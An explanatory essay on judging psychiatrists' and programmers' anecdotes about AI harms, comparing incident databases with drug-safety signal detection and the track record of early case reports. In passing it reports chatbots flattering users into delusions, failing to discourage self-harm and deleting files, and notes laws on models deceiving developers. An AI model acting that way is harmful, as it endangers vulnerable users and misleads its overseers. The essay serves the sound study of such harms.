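# Frontline practitioner anecdotes as evidence of AI harms

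## What practitioner reports are and what they could be reliable for

A practitioner report is an account of an AI failure or harm by a professional who encountered it while working with AI systems or with people who use them. Examples include a psychiatrist's post about patients whose delusions grew during long chatbot conversations and a programmer's account of a coding assistant deleting the wrong files. A single, unsystematic account is an anecdote. Professionals often publish these reports before anyone has studied the problem. Regulators, researchers and AI companies have to decide how much weight to give them, which depends on what they want to conclude.

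In a well-known example from August 11, 2025, Keith Sakata, a research psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, wrote on X that he had seen a dozen people hospitalized after "losing touch with reality because of AI". Dupré reported the post in *Research Psychiatrist Warns He’s Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis* for the news site Futurism. "AI psychosis" is a press term, not a formal diagnosis, and usually means delusional beliefs that emerge alongside heavy chatbot use.

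A reader learns from the post that a named doctor, trained to recognise psychosis, met twelve patients in whose illness he thought a chatbot had played a part. The post leaves out how many patients Sakata saw altogether, how many of those used chatbots without trouble, and what else was going on in the twelve patients' lives. It is also unclear how literally to take "because of". Later that month Sakata made a weaker claim than most readers would have taken from the post. He told a journalist, for Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, that AI "isn't causing psychosis" but speeds up and intensifies the illness in people who arrive with vulnerabilities.

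### Where the reporter stands

A developer who writes about a coding assistant is describing a tool she has used. She typed the instruction, saw the result, and can often check the log or repeat the request. But she may misjudge her own part in the failure, because problems caused by a vague instruction or a careless permission can look to her much like a fault in the tool.

Sakata, by contrast, saw a tool's effects on other people. A psychiatrist observes the illness directly but knows the patient's conversations with the AI mostly through what the patient remembers or agrees to show. That is why researchers at UCSF and Stanford have turned to patients' chat logs. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes this work. In the clinic, Sakata also sees the people who were harmed and almost none of those who weren't.

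Some professionals pass on what colleagues have told them. Such accounts can alert others quickly, but they are nearly impossible to count, because one patient can be reported through several routes. In January 2026 the New York Times published the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. Becker's Behavioral Health's summary of that article, *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, includes a healthcare professional on ADHD medication who became convinced, after two nights with a chatbot, that her dead brother was communicating with her. Futurism's *Doctors Say AI Use Is Almost Certainly Linked to Developing Psychosis* (2025) describes a 26-year-old woman, hospitalized twice, who believed that ChatGPT let her talk to her dead brother. UCSF psychiatrists describe a woman with no history of psychosis, probably the first such case in a peer-reviewed journal.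 These are almost certainly the same woman, and someone tallying reports could easily count her three times.

Ordinary users also write about AI failures, and in far greater numbers. Their accounts don't become practitioner reports just because they have a profession. Eugene Torres, whose story appears in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1106*, is a Manhattan accountant, but he described his own slide into delusion, so his account is a user's. The difference matters because Torres lived through the whole conversation, while a psychiatrist has seen hundreds of other patients and can tell whether this case is unusual. Most social media data mix the two groups, since usernames seldom reveal occupations. Experts can also have a particular interest in AI failures. Sakata tests language models for weaknesses and advises on safety benchmarks, so he knows what to look for and is more likely than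 most to go looking.

### Harm, incident and near miss

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of AI incidents, which are, roughly, events in which an AI system played a part in harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines harm broadly to include injury, psychological harm, financial loss, damage to property or reputation, interference with civil liberties and environmental damage, but not mere annoyance. A near miss is an event that could have ended in such harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents, but notes that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

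Official bodies still disagree on whether "incident" includes harm that has not happened, as a comparison in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, uses "incident" only for harm that has happened and "hazard" for harm that could plausibly follow.

| Definition | Does unrealised harm count as an incident? |
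|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes, as "near harm" |
| AIAAIC, another public repository | Yes, if the event "potentially causes harm" |
| OECD | No; it is a "hazard" |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | No |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | In part: some deception of a developer by its own model counts on raised risk alone |

The boundary matters for practitioners because much of their job is catching errors before they do damage. Atherton and McGregor accept a near harm only when something outside the system prevented the outcome. A robot qualifies if a worker stops it by cutting the power, but usually not if it shuts itself down. They also exclude errors that stay inside testing or private drafting, so a fabricated legal citation becomes an incident if a lawyer files it, but normally not if the lawyer removes it before filing. If a doctor corrects a wrong dose in a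 note just produced by an AI scribe (software that drafts the clinical record from the conversation), an editor could argue for or against including the case, since the doctor intervened from outside the system but the note was still a draft.

A signal is information suggesting a new or changed link between a product and a harm, strong enough to justify investigation but short of proof. Drug-safety agencies use a formal version that includes statistics. A formal evaluation is a planned test with set tasks and scoring, such as a benchmark, a red-team exercise (a deliberate attempt to provoke failures) or a controlled trial. Evaluations before release test for anticipated failures under controlled conditions, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that real use can produce others. Automated monitoring after release also leaves gaps, and in a study they cite of generative AI cloud services, humans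 reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### Four claims, and the evidence each one needs

People who ask whether practitioner reports are reliable may mean any of four claims, and evidence that settles one can be useless for judging another.

The easiest claim to support is that a given failure can occur. One genuine case is enough, however unusual the patient or programmer, so the report only has to show that the case is genuine, with a log, a transcript or a medical record. The UCSF case report does this for delusions. It concludes that even someone who has never been psychotic before can sometimes become delusional "in the context of immersive AI chatbot use".

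"In the context of" is careful phrasing, because it is harder to show that the AI caused the harm. How much harder depends on what the reporter can observe. If a coding agent's log contains the command that wiped a directory, the log is nearly enough to establish both the failure and its cause. Causes are less clear in the clinic. The woman who heard from her brother was restless and on ADHD medication, and either fact might matter. A causal claim requires a judgement about what would have happened without the chatbot, so an investigator needs the order of events, the competing explanations and, ideally, the conversation itself. Atherton and McGregor give database editors a rough version of this test, in which they judge whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. The test is used to decide what belongs in the collection, and Atherton and McGregor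 warn that a system can pass it without being the sole or even the main cause.

A rate needs a denominator, the number of people or uses among which the harm could have occurred, and a search that finds cases whether or not anyone chose to report them. Sakata's post has neither, so it is decent evidence that something is happening but no evidence of how often. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville also noticed a rise in patients with AI-related delusions, but there Zachary Bergson and colleagues checked the medical records. Psychiatric News summarised their study in *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at the center between December 2022 and April 2026, Bergson's team classified 28 as having AI psychosis, which is 0.013%, or about one in 7,700. Another 28 had delusions about AI but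 no evidence of having used it, so including them would have doubled the figure.

Even a well-defined denominator supports conclusions only about the group it counts. Vanderbilt's consists of everyone in mental health care at one centre, not everyone who uses a chatbot, and a medical record is likely to mention a chatbot only if somebody asked or the patient brought it up. Becker's Behavioral Health reported that one psychiatrist in the New York Times article had evaluated about 30 people in a year for violent felony charges, and that two of them had delusions that chatbot use had intensified. That is one in fifteen, some five hundred times the Vanderbilt share, but the figures do not conflict, because her 30 were a very unusual group. A survey can supply a different kind of denominator by asking a defined sample of professionals instead of waiting for them to post. In one by the American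 Psychological Association, described in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, as many as 77% of US psychologists reported that patients were using AI. That figure is a share of psychologists, not patients, and it measures AI use rather than harm.

For the same reason, the number of reported incidents can rise even while each use of a system becomes less likely to do harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that a raw count of incidents mixes together how readily people report, how widely they use the system and how often a use does harm. They tried to separate these for US conversations in which a user raised suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025. Their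 own estimate of such failures rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the conversations in which one could have happened rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from roughly 60% to a third. The estimate relies on OpenAI's published figures and assumes that other companies' chatbots behave similarly, and they rate their confidence as medium.

The hardest claim to support is that the harm is worse for one product or one group, because it takes two comparable measurements. The Vanderbilt study has such a comparison for groups. In it, 61% of the patients with AI psychosis were in their first psychotic episode, against 29% of those with AI-themed delusions and no sign of AI use. Each group had 28 patients, so that is about 17 people against 8. The evidence that a particular product is worse is weaker. Of the 28 AI psychosis cases, 24 came after the May 2024 release of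 GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a documented tendency to flatter its users, and the researchers noted the timing. But the timing alone cannot show whether the model was more harmful or just more widely used. More than half of the study period also fell after the release, and ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected.

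### How an account reaches a public database

Anyone looking beyond individual posts will probably turn to the public incident databases, which consist largely of news. Anyone may submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which held 6,173 reports by May 2026 (McGregor 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). But Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions received by the time of their study, mostly news articles, and that most contributors had read about an incident and then submitted the article. Human editors decide what qualifies and group reports of the same event.

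Atherton and McGregor let editors base a new record on a practitioner's own post, but rank it last among four kinds of source, behind official documents, independent reporting, and specialised or local sources. Editors must also be able to identify a specific event, including what happened, to whom and in what setting, and they normally exclude aggregate claims that nobody can break down into events. These requirements are particularly awkward for clinicians, because a psychiatrist bound by confidentiality can often publish little except an aggregate. The one exception is that a "variant", a new case with the same system, causes and harms as a known incident, need not have appeared anywhere else first.

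The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor has relied on news alone. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories, and another model writes the title and summary from three of the articles. Coverage that appears more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry. Nobody at the OECD independently verifies the stories. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) announced a route for direct submissions that March in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, but it was still under development in September.

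Sakata's twelve patients appear in both the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database. The monitor added an entry the day after his post, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Wave of Psychosis and Mental Health Crises* (2025). In its machine-written summary, psychiatrists reported a "surge" in cases, with "at least 12 hospitalizations and one fatality". The AI Incident Database includes the patients through a Futurism article that retells a Wall Street Journal story. There they are described as having "AI-induced psychosis", although the same article quotes Sakata as saying that the technology might not introduce the delusion. A study of 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients also produced an entry in the monitor, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), so a tally of entries would give it the same weight as one doctor's thread.

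Most practitioners' experience of AI harm never reaches an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a case must pass: someone must detect the harm, recognise the AI's part in it, record it and disclose it, and a database must then pick up the report and judge it within scope. If half of all cases passed each filter, an invented figure, fewer than two in a hundred would pass all six. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, says that journalists cover only a subset of incidents and that contributors submit only some of those.

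The surviving reports are also skewed. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, warns that dependence on the media over-represents large companies in the English-speaking world, which undermines rankings of products by number of entries. According to Booth, more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer, so a ranking would omit them. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, every account had come through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and slow harms such as growing dependency were probably under-counted because they rarely produce a discrete event to report. A therapist may watch that kind of harm build up in a patient over many months without any single event that a newspaper could cover.

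## How drug safety turns single reports into a signal

Drug regulators have worked for decades with evidence like practitioner reports. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale, relies heavily on spontaneous reporting. Doctors, pharmacists and patients decide for themselves whether to report a suspected reaction, and nobody systematically follows everyone who took the drug. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues trace the duty of US companies to report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) back to a 1962 law, and propose a similar system for AI. When the FDA began merging its seven databases in 2026, it was processing about 6 million reports a year on drugs, vaccines, medical devices, food and other products.

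A single drug safety report may be as weak as a post on X. Regulators can use these reports because each one goes through the same steps before anyone draws a conclusion. Several of those steps have no equivalent yet for AI.

### What a report must contain

Suppose a patient bruises badly two weeks after starting a new drug, and a blood test finds very few platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. The patient's doctor suspects the drug and writes to its maker or to the regulator. The doctor doesn't have to show that the drug was responsible, since assessors judge causation later. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), in force in the EU since March 2026, treats a spontaneous report like this one as implying a suspected link even if the reporter states none.

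A report needs four elements: a patient, a reporter, a suspect drug and an adverse event. The patient and the reporter must be "identifiable", meaning only that there is reason to believe they exist. A patient's sex or age group is enough, and so is a reporter's profession, but a social media username is not. A second-hand account is incomplete, and the company should try to confirm that a real patient and a first-hand reporter exist. The event must also be specific. *What should not be reported from the Patient Support Programme*, from the Czech regulator SÚKL, gives "he felt ill" as an example of an invalid description.

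Keith Sakata's post about a dozen hospitalized people lacks two of the four elements. He is a named psychiatrist and psychosis is a specific event, but "AI" is not a product, and a bare number does not identify a patient. The European Medicines Agency gives almost the same example, "Twenty patients experienced…", of a statement that a company must follow up before it can create a report. Sakata could have turned his post into twelve reports by adding only each patient's sex or age group and the name of the chatbot. Confidentiality would have been less of an obstacle in reports to a regulator, which can hold case details that a psychiatrist could never publish.

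Some countries also collect reports of medication errors caught before reaching a patient, and these reports don't require a patient. A similar rule for AI would cover a wrong dose that a doctor corrects in an AI scribe's draft.

A drug company has at most 15 days to send the regulator a report of a reaction that is both serious and unexpected. "Serious" covers death, a threat to life, hospitalization, lasting disability, birth defects and other medically important events. "Unexpected" means that the reaction isn't on the product's label, or is listed there only in a milder or different form. The company must keep the reporter's wording and record its own opinion separately, so that an assessor can see what the doctor wrote.

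### Coding the event and merging duplicates

One doctor may write "low platelets" and another "thrombocytopenia", the medical name for the same thing. Coders translate both into terms from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, or MedDRA, which arranges its terms in five levels from very specific to very broad. Australia's regulator, the TGA, publishes adverse events under MedDRA's "preferred terms", each standing for a single medical concept. Drug names need coding too, because one substance may be sold under dozens of names. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the dictionary of medicines behind EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected reactions, had 1,434,187 entries at the end of 2025.

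The same patient can also enter a database several times. She and two of her doctors may each report the reaction, or one doctor may report it to both the company and the regulator. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI Addendum I* (2017) cites a study of US reports of low platelets after quinine, which found that 20% of 141 reports were duplicates. The Agency's software first groups reports by country, sex and age, then scores how closely the other details match. A person makes the final decision, because two records can look identical and still describe different patients, such as newborns at one clinic who get the same vaccine and the same sore spot afterwards. Staff merge confirmed duplicates into a single "master case".

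Duplicates distort screening most when there are few reports, because common methods can flag a drug based on only three. If duplicates weren't merged, reports about the woman who believed she was hearing from her dead brother through ChatGPT would probably be enough to meet that minimum.

### The two-by-two table

Software then searches the coded reports for disproportionality, meaning that an event makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. For each drug-event pair, it sorts all the reports in the database into four cells. In this invented example, drug A has 1,000 reports and all other drugs together have 40,000.

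| | Reports that name the event | Reports that don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 39,800 | 40,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, divides one share by the other:

PRR = (a/(a+b)) / (c/(c+d)) = (30/1,000) / (200/40,000) = 3% / 0.5% = 6

The event takes up six times as large a share of drug A's reports as of everyone else's. A close relative, the reporting odds ratio, compares reports that name the event with reports that don't:

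ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = (30/970) / (200/39,800) ≈ 6.2

The two results are close because the event is uncommon in both rows. They diverge when the event is common. For example, if it appeared in half of drug A's reports and a tenth of the others, the PRR would be 5 and the odds ratio would be 9.

A large ratio can arise by chance, so screeners set minimum conditions. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed their method on the UK's Yellow Card reports, and their criteria became a common default: at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and 4 corresponds roughly to the usual 5% level of significance. Drug A's chi-squared value is over 100. A study registered with the European Medicines Agency used a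 different rule, which also requires three reports but replaces the other two conditions with a 95% confidence interval for the ratio that lies entirely above 1. Drug A's interval runs from about 4.1 to 8.8, so it passes this test too. The agency calls a statistical flag of this kind a "signal of disproportionate reporting", which is not yet a signal in the full sense because nobody has read the cases.

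These rules are fragile when counts are small. A drug with 100 reports, three of which mention the event, also has a PRR of 6 and passes, but its interval runs from about 2 to 18. If one of the three reports is a duplicate, the flag disappears. The problem is worse for rare events: if an event appears in one of every 10,000 reports on other drugs, a single mention among 20 reports on a new drug gives a ratio of 500.

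Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage, which pulls an estimate towards 1 when there is little evidence for it. A simple version adds one half to both the observed number of reports and the number expected from the other drugs, then divides the first by the second. The new drug has 1 report and an expected count of 0.002, so its ratio falls from 500 to 1.5/0.502, or about 3. Drug A has 30 reports and an expected count of 5, so its ratio falls only from 6 to 30.5/5.5, or about 5.5. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which runs the World Health Organization's global database, uses a measure built on the same idea.

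### Why the ratio is not a risk

The table does not record how many people took drug A, so a PRR of 6 does not mean that the drug makes the event six times as likely. The 30 reports would amount to one in about 1,700 users if 50,000 people took the drug, and one in about 170,000 if 5 million did. The PRR is 6 in both cases. Neither fraction would be a true rate, because many reactions go unreported. Rothman, Lanes and Sacks (2004) liken the PRR to the proportional mortality ratio, an old measure that compares causes of death among people who have died and does not count the living.

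The ratio can also change without any change in the drug's safety. If drug A receives another 1,000 reports, all about nausea, the share of its reports that mention the original event drops from 3% to 1.5%, and the PRR halves. Publicity about the event can likewise raise the ratio.

The ratio could suit AI because it needs no count of users, which outsiders seldom have. In principle, an analyst could check whether delusions make up a larger share of the reports about one chatbot than of the reports about its rivals. But the calculation depends on cells b and d, the ordinary reports of other problems, and a database built from news stories has hardly any of those. A newspaper may cover a hospitalization, but not the many routine complaints that would show how unusual it was. The comparison also weakens if one product dominates the database, since there may be only a handful of reports about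 all other chatbots.

### From a flag to a changed label

Once software has flagged a drug-reaction pair, assessors read the reports behind it. They check whether the evidence supports the diagnosis, whether the timing makes the drug a plausible cause, what else could explain the reaction and what information is missing. A good report describes the patient's history, test results and outcome in a narrative that an assessor can follow without other documents. If a report lacks this information, staff ask the doctor for it, starting with reactions that are both serious and unexpected.

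Figures from the European Medicines Agency show how little of the material passes this review. In 2025 EudraVigilance received 1,765,581 reports on medicines in ordinary use, concerning about 1.13 million patients. Regulators screened 14,555 statistical summaries covering 2,799 substances. The Agency's staff examined 1,201 potential signals in detail, some of which came from the scientific literature and other sources. The EU's expert committee on drug safety then assessed 60 confirmed signals. National authorities, which screen many medicines themselves, contributed 27 of these, and the Agency contributed 33, or roughly one in 36 of the potential signals it had examined.

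By the end of the year, 26 of the 60 had led to a recommendation to change the information given to doctors and patients. Twelve needed only routine monitoring, 21 were still under evaluation, and one, about elderly people hospitalized after a chikungunya vaccine, had gone to a formal EU review. One of the 26 involved a new aspect of a known problem, the loss of white blood cells in patients on the antipsychotic clozapine, and also led to a letter to health professionals. Regulators can also require a company to carry out a new study when the reports raise a question they cannot settle.

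### How far a chatbot resembles a drug

Each step relies on facts about medicines that are easy to overlook because they are so ordinary.

| What the method relies on | A medicine | A general-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| A stable product | The same substance in every packet, often for decades | The developer can change it without notice |
| A known dose | So many milligrams a day | Output that depends on the prompt and the conversation so far |
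| A record of exposure | Prescriptions and sales | Usage logs that outsiders cannot open |
| Agreed names for events | MedDRA | No agreed codes |
| A list of known reactions | The product label | No standard equivalent |
| A maker with a legal duty to report | Yes | In few places, and for a narrow range of events |

Version logs would solve much of the problem of changing products. A developer can record which model, settings and hidden instructions produced each conversation and give the user a reference number. A psychiatrist could then quote that number as a pharmacist quotes a medicine's batch number. Even with logs, an answer about a chatbot may come after the company has replaced the version in question. When a drug signal takes a year or more to assess, as some of the 21 unfinished ones may, the answer is still useful because people are still taking the same drug. But a developer can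 correct a fault for every user overnight, while a new drug label works only if doctors read it.

Agreed event codes are also feasible. MedDRA already has terms for delusions and other psychiatric conditions, so clinicians could use it unchanged in their reports. A lawyer reporting an invented citation or a programmer reporting an empty directory would need new codes. The codes would also have to record the system's behaviour separately from the harm, because the same flattery might feed one user's delusion and lead another to make a bad investment. A published list of known failures could serve part of the purpose of a drug label and let reviewers prioritise unfamiliar ones. The difficulty is getting organisations to adopt the same scheme. Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU law requires some developers to monitor their systems after release but specifies no method for analysing what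 they find.

Companies hold the usage data, so outsiders have to estimate usage until a law or an agreement gives them access. Mengesha and colleagues place the most confidence in direct measurement, followed by combinations of partial sources and then expert judgement. For voice-cloning fraud, for example, an analyst might combine census data on age with surveys of how often people encounter such scams. The researchers recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred. Even with better access, analysts would have to choose what to count, since a harm that builds up over weeks of immersive conversation may depend much more on hours of use than on the number of users.

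Legislators could give AI developers the same duties as drug companies, but so far they have imposed only limited ones. As of May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, only the EU, California and New York had laws requiring reports of AI incidents. The EU's rules cover "high-risk" systems and the general-purpose models it classes as posing systemic risk. New York's law starts in 2027. Both state laws apply to a handful of leading developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Neither state law would normally cover a patient hospitalized with delusions.

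Two of the drug rules would have striking effects if legislators applied them to AI. When a journal article names a substance but not a brand, each company that sells it must presume that the product was its own unless it can show otherwise. A similar presumption for AI could make someone responsible for handling many reports whose developer is unknown, although legislators would first have to decide whether that was the model's developer, the firm that built an app on it or the hospital that bought the app. Drug companies must also regularly screen their own websites and apps for signs of adverse reactions. Because a chatbot is an app run by its maker, the equivalent rule would require AI companies to search users' conversations for signs of harm, which would clearly reduce users' privacy.

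Chatbot use has no equivalent of a drug dose, and no log or law can supply one, because two people can use the same version for the same number of hours and read entirely different things. A transcript gives an investigator an exact record of what a person was exposed to, which a drug assessor lacks, but it helps mainly with that person's case. Adding up 30 reports about drug A makes sense because 30 people took the same substance, whereas 30 people who talked to the same chatbot may have had little in common beyond the brand.

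Analysts can partly solve this problem by defining the exposure more narrowly, for instance as conversations in which the system endorsed a delusional belief. They are then counting a behaviour instead of a product, so someone has to read or classify the conversations to find it. But a person who is already becoming ill will write differently and may get different replies, so the illness can help produce the exposure. Drug assessors face a similar problem because doctors give drugs to people who are already sick, though a patient's symptoms don't change what is in the tablet.

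### What supporters of AI reporting answer

Supporters of pharmacovigilance for AI concede much of this. Gailmard and colleagues accept that reports cannot convey the size of a risk without data on how much people use a system and for what, and that the scheme depends on reporters who can recognise a reportable event. They defend reporting as a way to discover unforeseen failures. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by three of the same authors, argues that the most serious risks often appear only after release. A report that reveals such a failure is useful even if nobody knows how common the failure is. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly calls reporting systems a "critical first step" towards using data to judge the costs and benefits of regulation.

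Computer security offers a partial answer to the objection that AI changes too fast, because people have reported faults in constantly changing software since the late 1980s. Gailmard and colleagues cite a US government pilot scheme that warned more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems and led to over 3 million fixes. This is a good precedent for a coding assistant that deletes files, because other programmers can try to reproduce the fault, but a poor one for a delusion that grew over three months of conversation.

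The proposed design would make reporting compulsory for AI developers, at first only for a short list of severe events, and voluntary for everyone else. Reporters would have some protection from liability, and existing agencies would take the reports in their own fields, so that a failure in an AI medical device would go to the FDA. A short list keeps regulators from receiving too many trivial reports. But it conflicts with the statistics of drug safety, because a register of only severe events lacks the ordinary reports that fill cells b and d. To calculate ratios, regulators would need a broad and steady flow of minor complaints from voluntary reporters, coded as carefully as the severe events.

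That would cost money. The Stanford HAI brief says such systems need not involve massive new spending and can grow in stages, which is plausible for a small register. But the FDA put the cost of running its old databases at about $37 million a year, while the US AI Safety Institute's entire budget was $10 million in 2024, according to Gailmard and colleagues.

A cheaper approach is to investigate individual cases in depth. In 1998, academic researchers in the United States set up a project called RADAR to do this with reports of serious drug reactions. Gailmard and colleagues credit it with finding reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that trials and routine reporting had missed, some of which led to new drug labels. An AI version could begin with a few dozen cases in which clinicians had obtained the transcripts and medical records, years before anyone had the codes and background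 counts to calculate a ratio.

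## How early case reports have fared when checked

An investigator could learn a good deal from a few dozen well-documented cases, but it would still help to know how often suspicions of this kind prove right. Research on drug safety gives a partial answer, because doctors have long published case reports, short accounts of one or a few patients, and researchers have gone back to old ones to see whether the suspicions in them were later confirmed.

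Three measures describe the track record of early case reports. Positive predictive value is the share of reported suspected harms that turn out to be real. Sensitivity is the share of real harms that the reports identify. Lead time is how much earlier the reports identify a harm than another method would have.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 suspected links between products and harms, 50 are real. Reports flag 60% of the real links and 5% of the false ones.

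True alarms: 0.60 × 50 = 30

False alarms: 0.05 × 950 = 47.5, or about 48

Positive predictive value: 30 / (30 + 47.5) ≈ 39%

Suppose reporters assess 1,000 possible links, of which 50 are real harms. If they catch 30 of the real ones and wrongly flag 5% of the 950 false ones, they raise about 48 false alarms, so most of their alarms are false. If 200 of the links were real, the same reporters would raise 120 true alarms and 40 false ones, and 75% of their alarms would be true. If only 10 were real, about 11% would be. Equally careful reporters can therefore differ widely in how often their alarms are right, depending on how common real harms are in their field.

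Whether 39% is high enough depends on what action an alarm leads to. M is the loss from ignoring a real harm, and F is the loss from acting on a false alarm. In the simplest case, where acting prevents the harm completely, acting on a signal is worthwhile when the chance that it is real exceeds F / (F + M). If M is nine times F, a 10% chance is enough. If they are equal, the chance must exceed 50%. At 39%, acting makes sense as long as M is at least about 1.6 times F. Asking a company to search its logs is a small burden, so a regulator can do it on the basis of a doubtful report. Withdrawing a useful product requires much better evidence.

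### First reports from 1963

*Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Venning, 1982) is the classic attempt to measure how often such reports turn out to be right. Venning, a medical officer in the British health department, searched the 1963 issues of four leading medical journals for first reports of suspected reactions and found 52. Five came from deliberate studies, and the other 47 were anecdotes, many about a single patient.

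Venning judged the original report convincing by itself in 28 of the 47. Some patients collapsed immediately after receiving a drug. Others had a familiar reaction to a new form of an old drug, such as stomach bleeding from a brand of aspirin whose maker had claimed it was safe in that respect. In five reports, the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again. Aronson and Hauben argue in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* that some single cases can settle whether a drug caused a reaction.

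That left 19 reports that needed checking. Venning looked for confirmation in textbooks, two databases of medical literature and the British regulator's files. After 18 years, seven of the suspicions had become generally accepted and 12 had not.

The predictive value of the early reports is 74% if all 47 are counted (35 correct), but 37% if only the 19 doubtful ones are (7 correct). Vandenbroucke (2001), in *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series*, used the first figure and called the record "amazingly good". Venning was more cautious, and warned that at worst about two-thirds of the doubtful reports were false alarms, which was no basis for regulatory action. The caution seems right, because Venning searched for later evidence only on those 19 reports. The other 28 count as correct because one expert found them convincing. That may well be a sound judgement about a patient who collapses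 during an injection, but it is not a test of prediction.

The 12 failures are not necessarily errors. Eight concerned rare conditions, mostly blood disorders, and Venning found no further published reports of them with the same drugs. For one, a loss of white blood cells after taking the antidepressant amitriptyline, the regulator had received a few more reports, but nobody had validated them. The eight could have been coincidences, or real but extremely rare reactions. The other four concerned common problems, such as hair loss in women taking the contraceptive pill. More anecdotes about hair loss appeared, but Venning did not count them as confirmation. Many women lose hair whether or not they take the pill, so even a hundred more anecdotes would not have shown that the pill was the cause.

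### Suspicions that nobody tests

Doctors' suspicions about drug reactions often get no proper test. In *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Loke, Price and colleagues (2006) collected the case reports that five medical journals published in 1997 and excluded reactions already known. Of the 63 suspected reactions that remained, 52 (83%) had received no further detailed evaluation about six years later. Controlled studies supported the suspicion in three cases.

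A success rate of 3 in 63, or 5%, would count all 52 untested suspicions as false. If all 52 were true, the rate would be at least 87%. Because most of the suspicions were never checked, the study is better evidence of researchers' priorities than of how accurate the doctors' reports were.

Drug reference books sometimes listed suspected reactions before they were confirmed. For the 48 drugs that appeared in the two British reference works the researchers consulted, one work added the suspected reaction in 15 instances and the other in seven. In each work, only one of the added reactions had been confirmed. Whether a doctor found a warning when looking up a drug could therefore have little to do with the evidence.

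Statistical screening has not solved this problem. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) followed 56 new signals that researchers had found by screening report databases for disproportionality. Other articles had cited the original papers a median of seven times, but no later study had confirmed any of the signals, and one cohort study had contradicted one. Some of the papers were only about two years old at the time of the search, so a few signals may still be confirmed.

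Signals fare better when a regulator chooses them and has a duty to resolve them. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) covers 603 potential signals that the FDA announced between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 and had acted on 322 of those (78%), nearly always by changing the drug's label. But regulatory action is not strong proof that a signal was correct. The researchers also examined signals from 2014 and 2015 and found relevant published studies for 57 that had been resolved. The studies corroborated what the agency had done in only 17 of those cases. The agency may have had unpublished evidence, or it may have decided that a warning was easy enough to justify on a suspicion.

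### What case reports catch, and how soon

Sensitivity is harder to measure than predictive value because nobody can count the harms that remain undiscovered. Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, traced the discovery of 18 important drug reactions and found that the first alert was almost always an anecdote, but the study could only include reactions that somebody had eventually discovered.

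Drawing on a review of workplace poisons, Vandenbroucke suggests a "rule of four" as a rough guide to which harms observers are likely to miss. For a poison's harm to be discovered without a planned study, one doctor or agency must see at least four cases within a fairly short time, and the exposure must make the illness at least four times as likely. Smaller increases in common illnesses escape notice.

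Suppose a chatbot raised the rate of depression among its users by 20%. Even if everyone in the area used it, a therapist who normally sees 50 new patients with depression a year would see 60, and could easily attribute the increase to a busy year. A chatbot that gave a few people bizarre delusions would attract attention much sooner, though it might harm far fewer people.

Early reports can also do little good. One of the reports Venning followed was the first account of a heart attack in a woman on the pill. A study supported the link seven years later, but doctors generally accepted it only 13 years after the first report, following further controlled studies.

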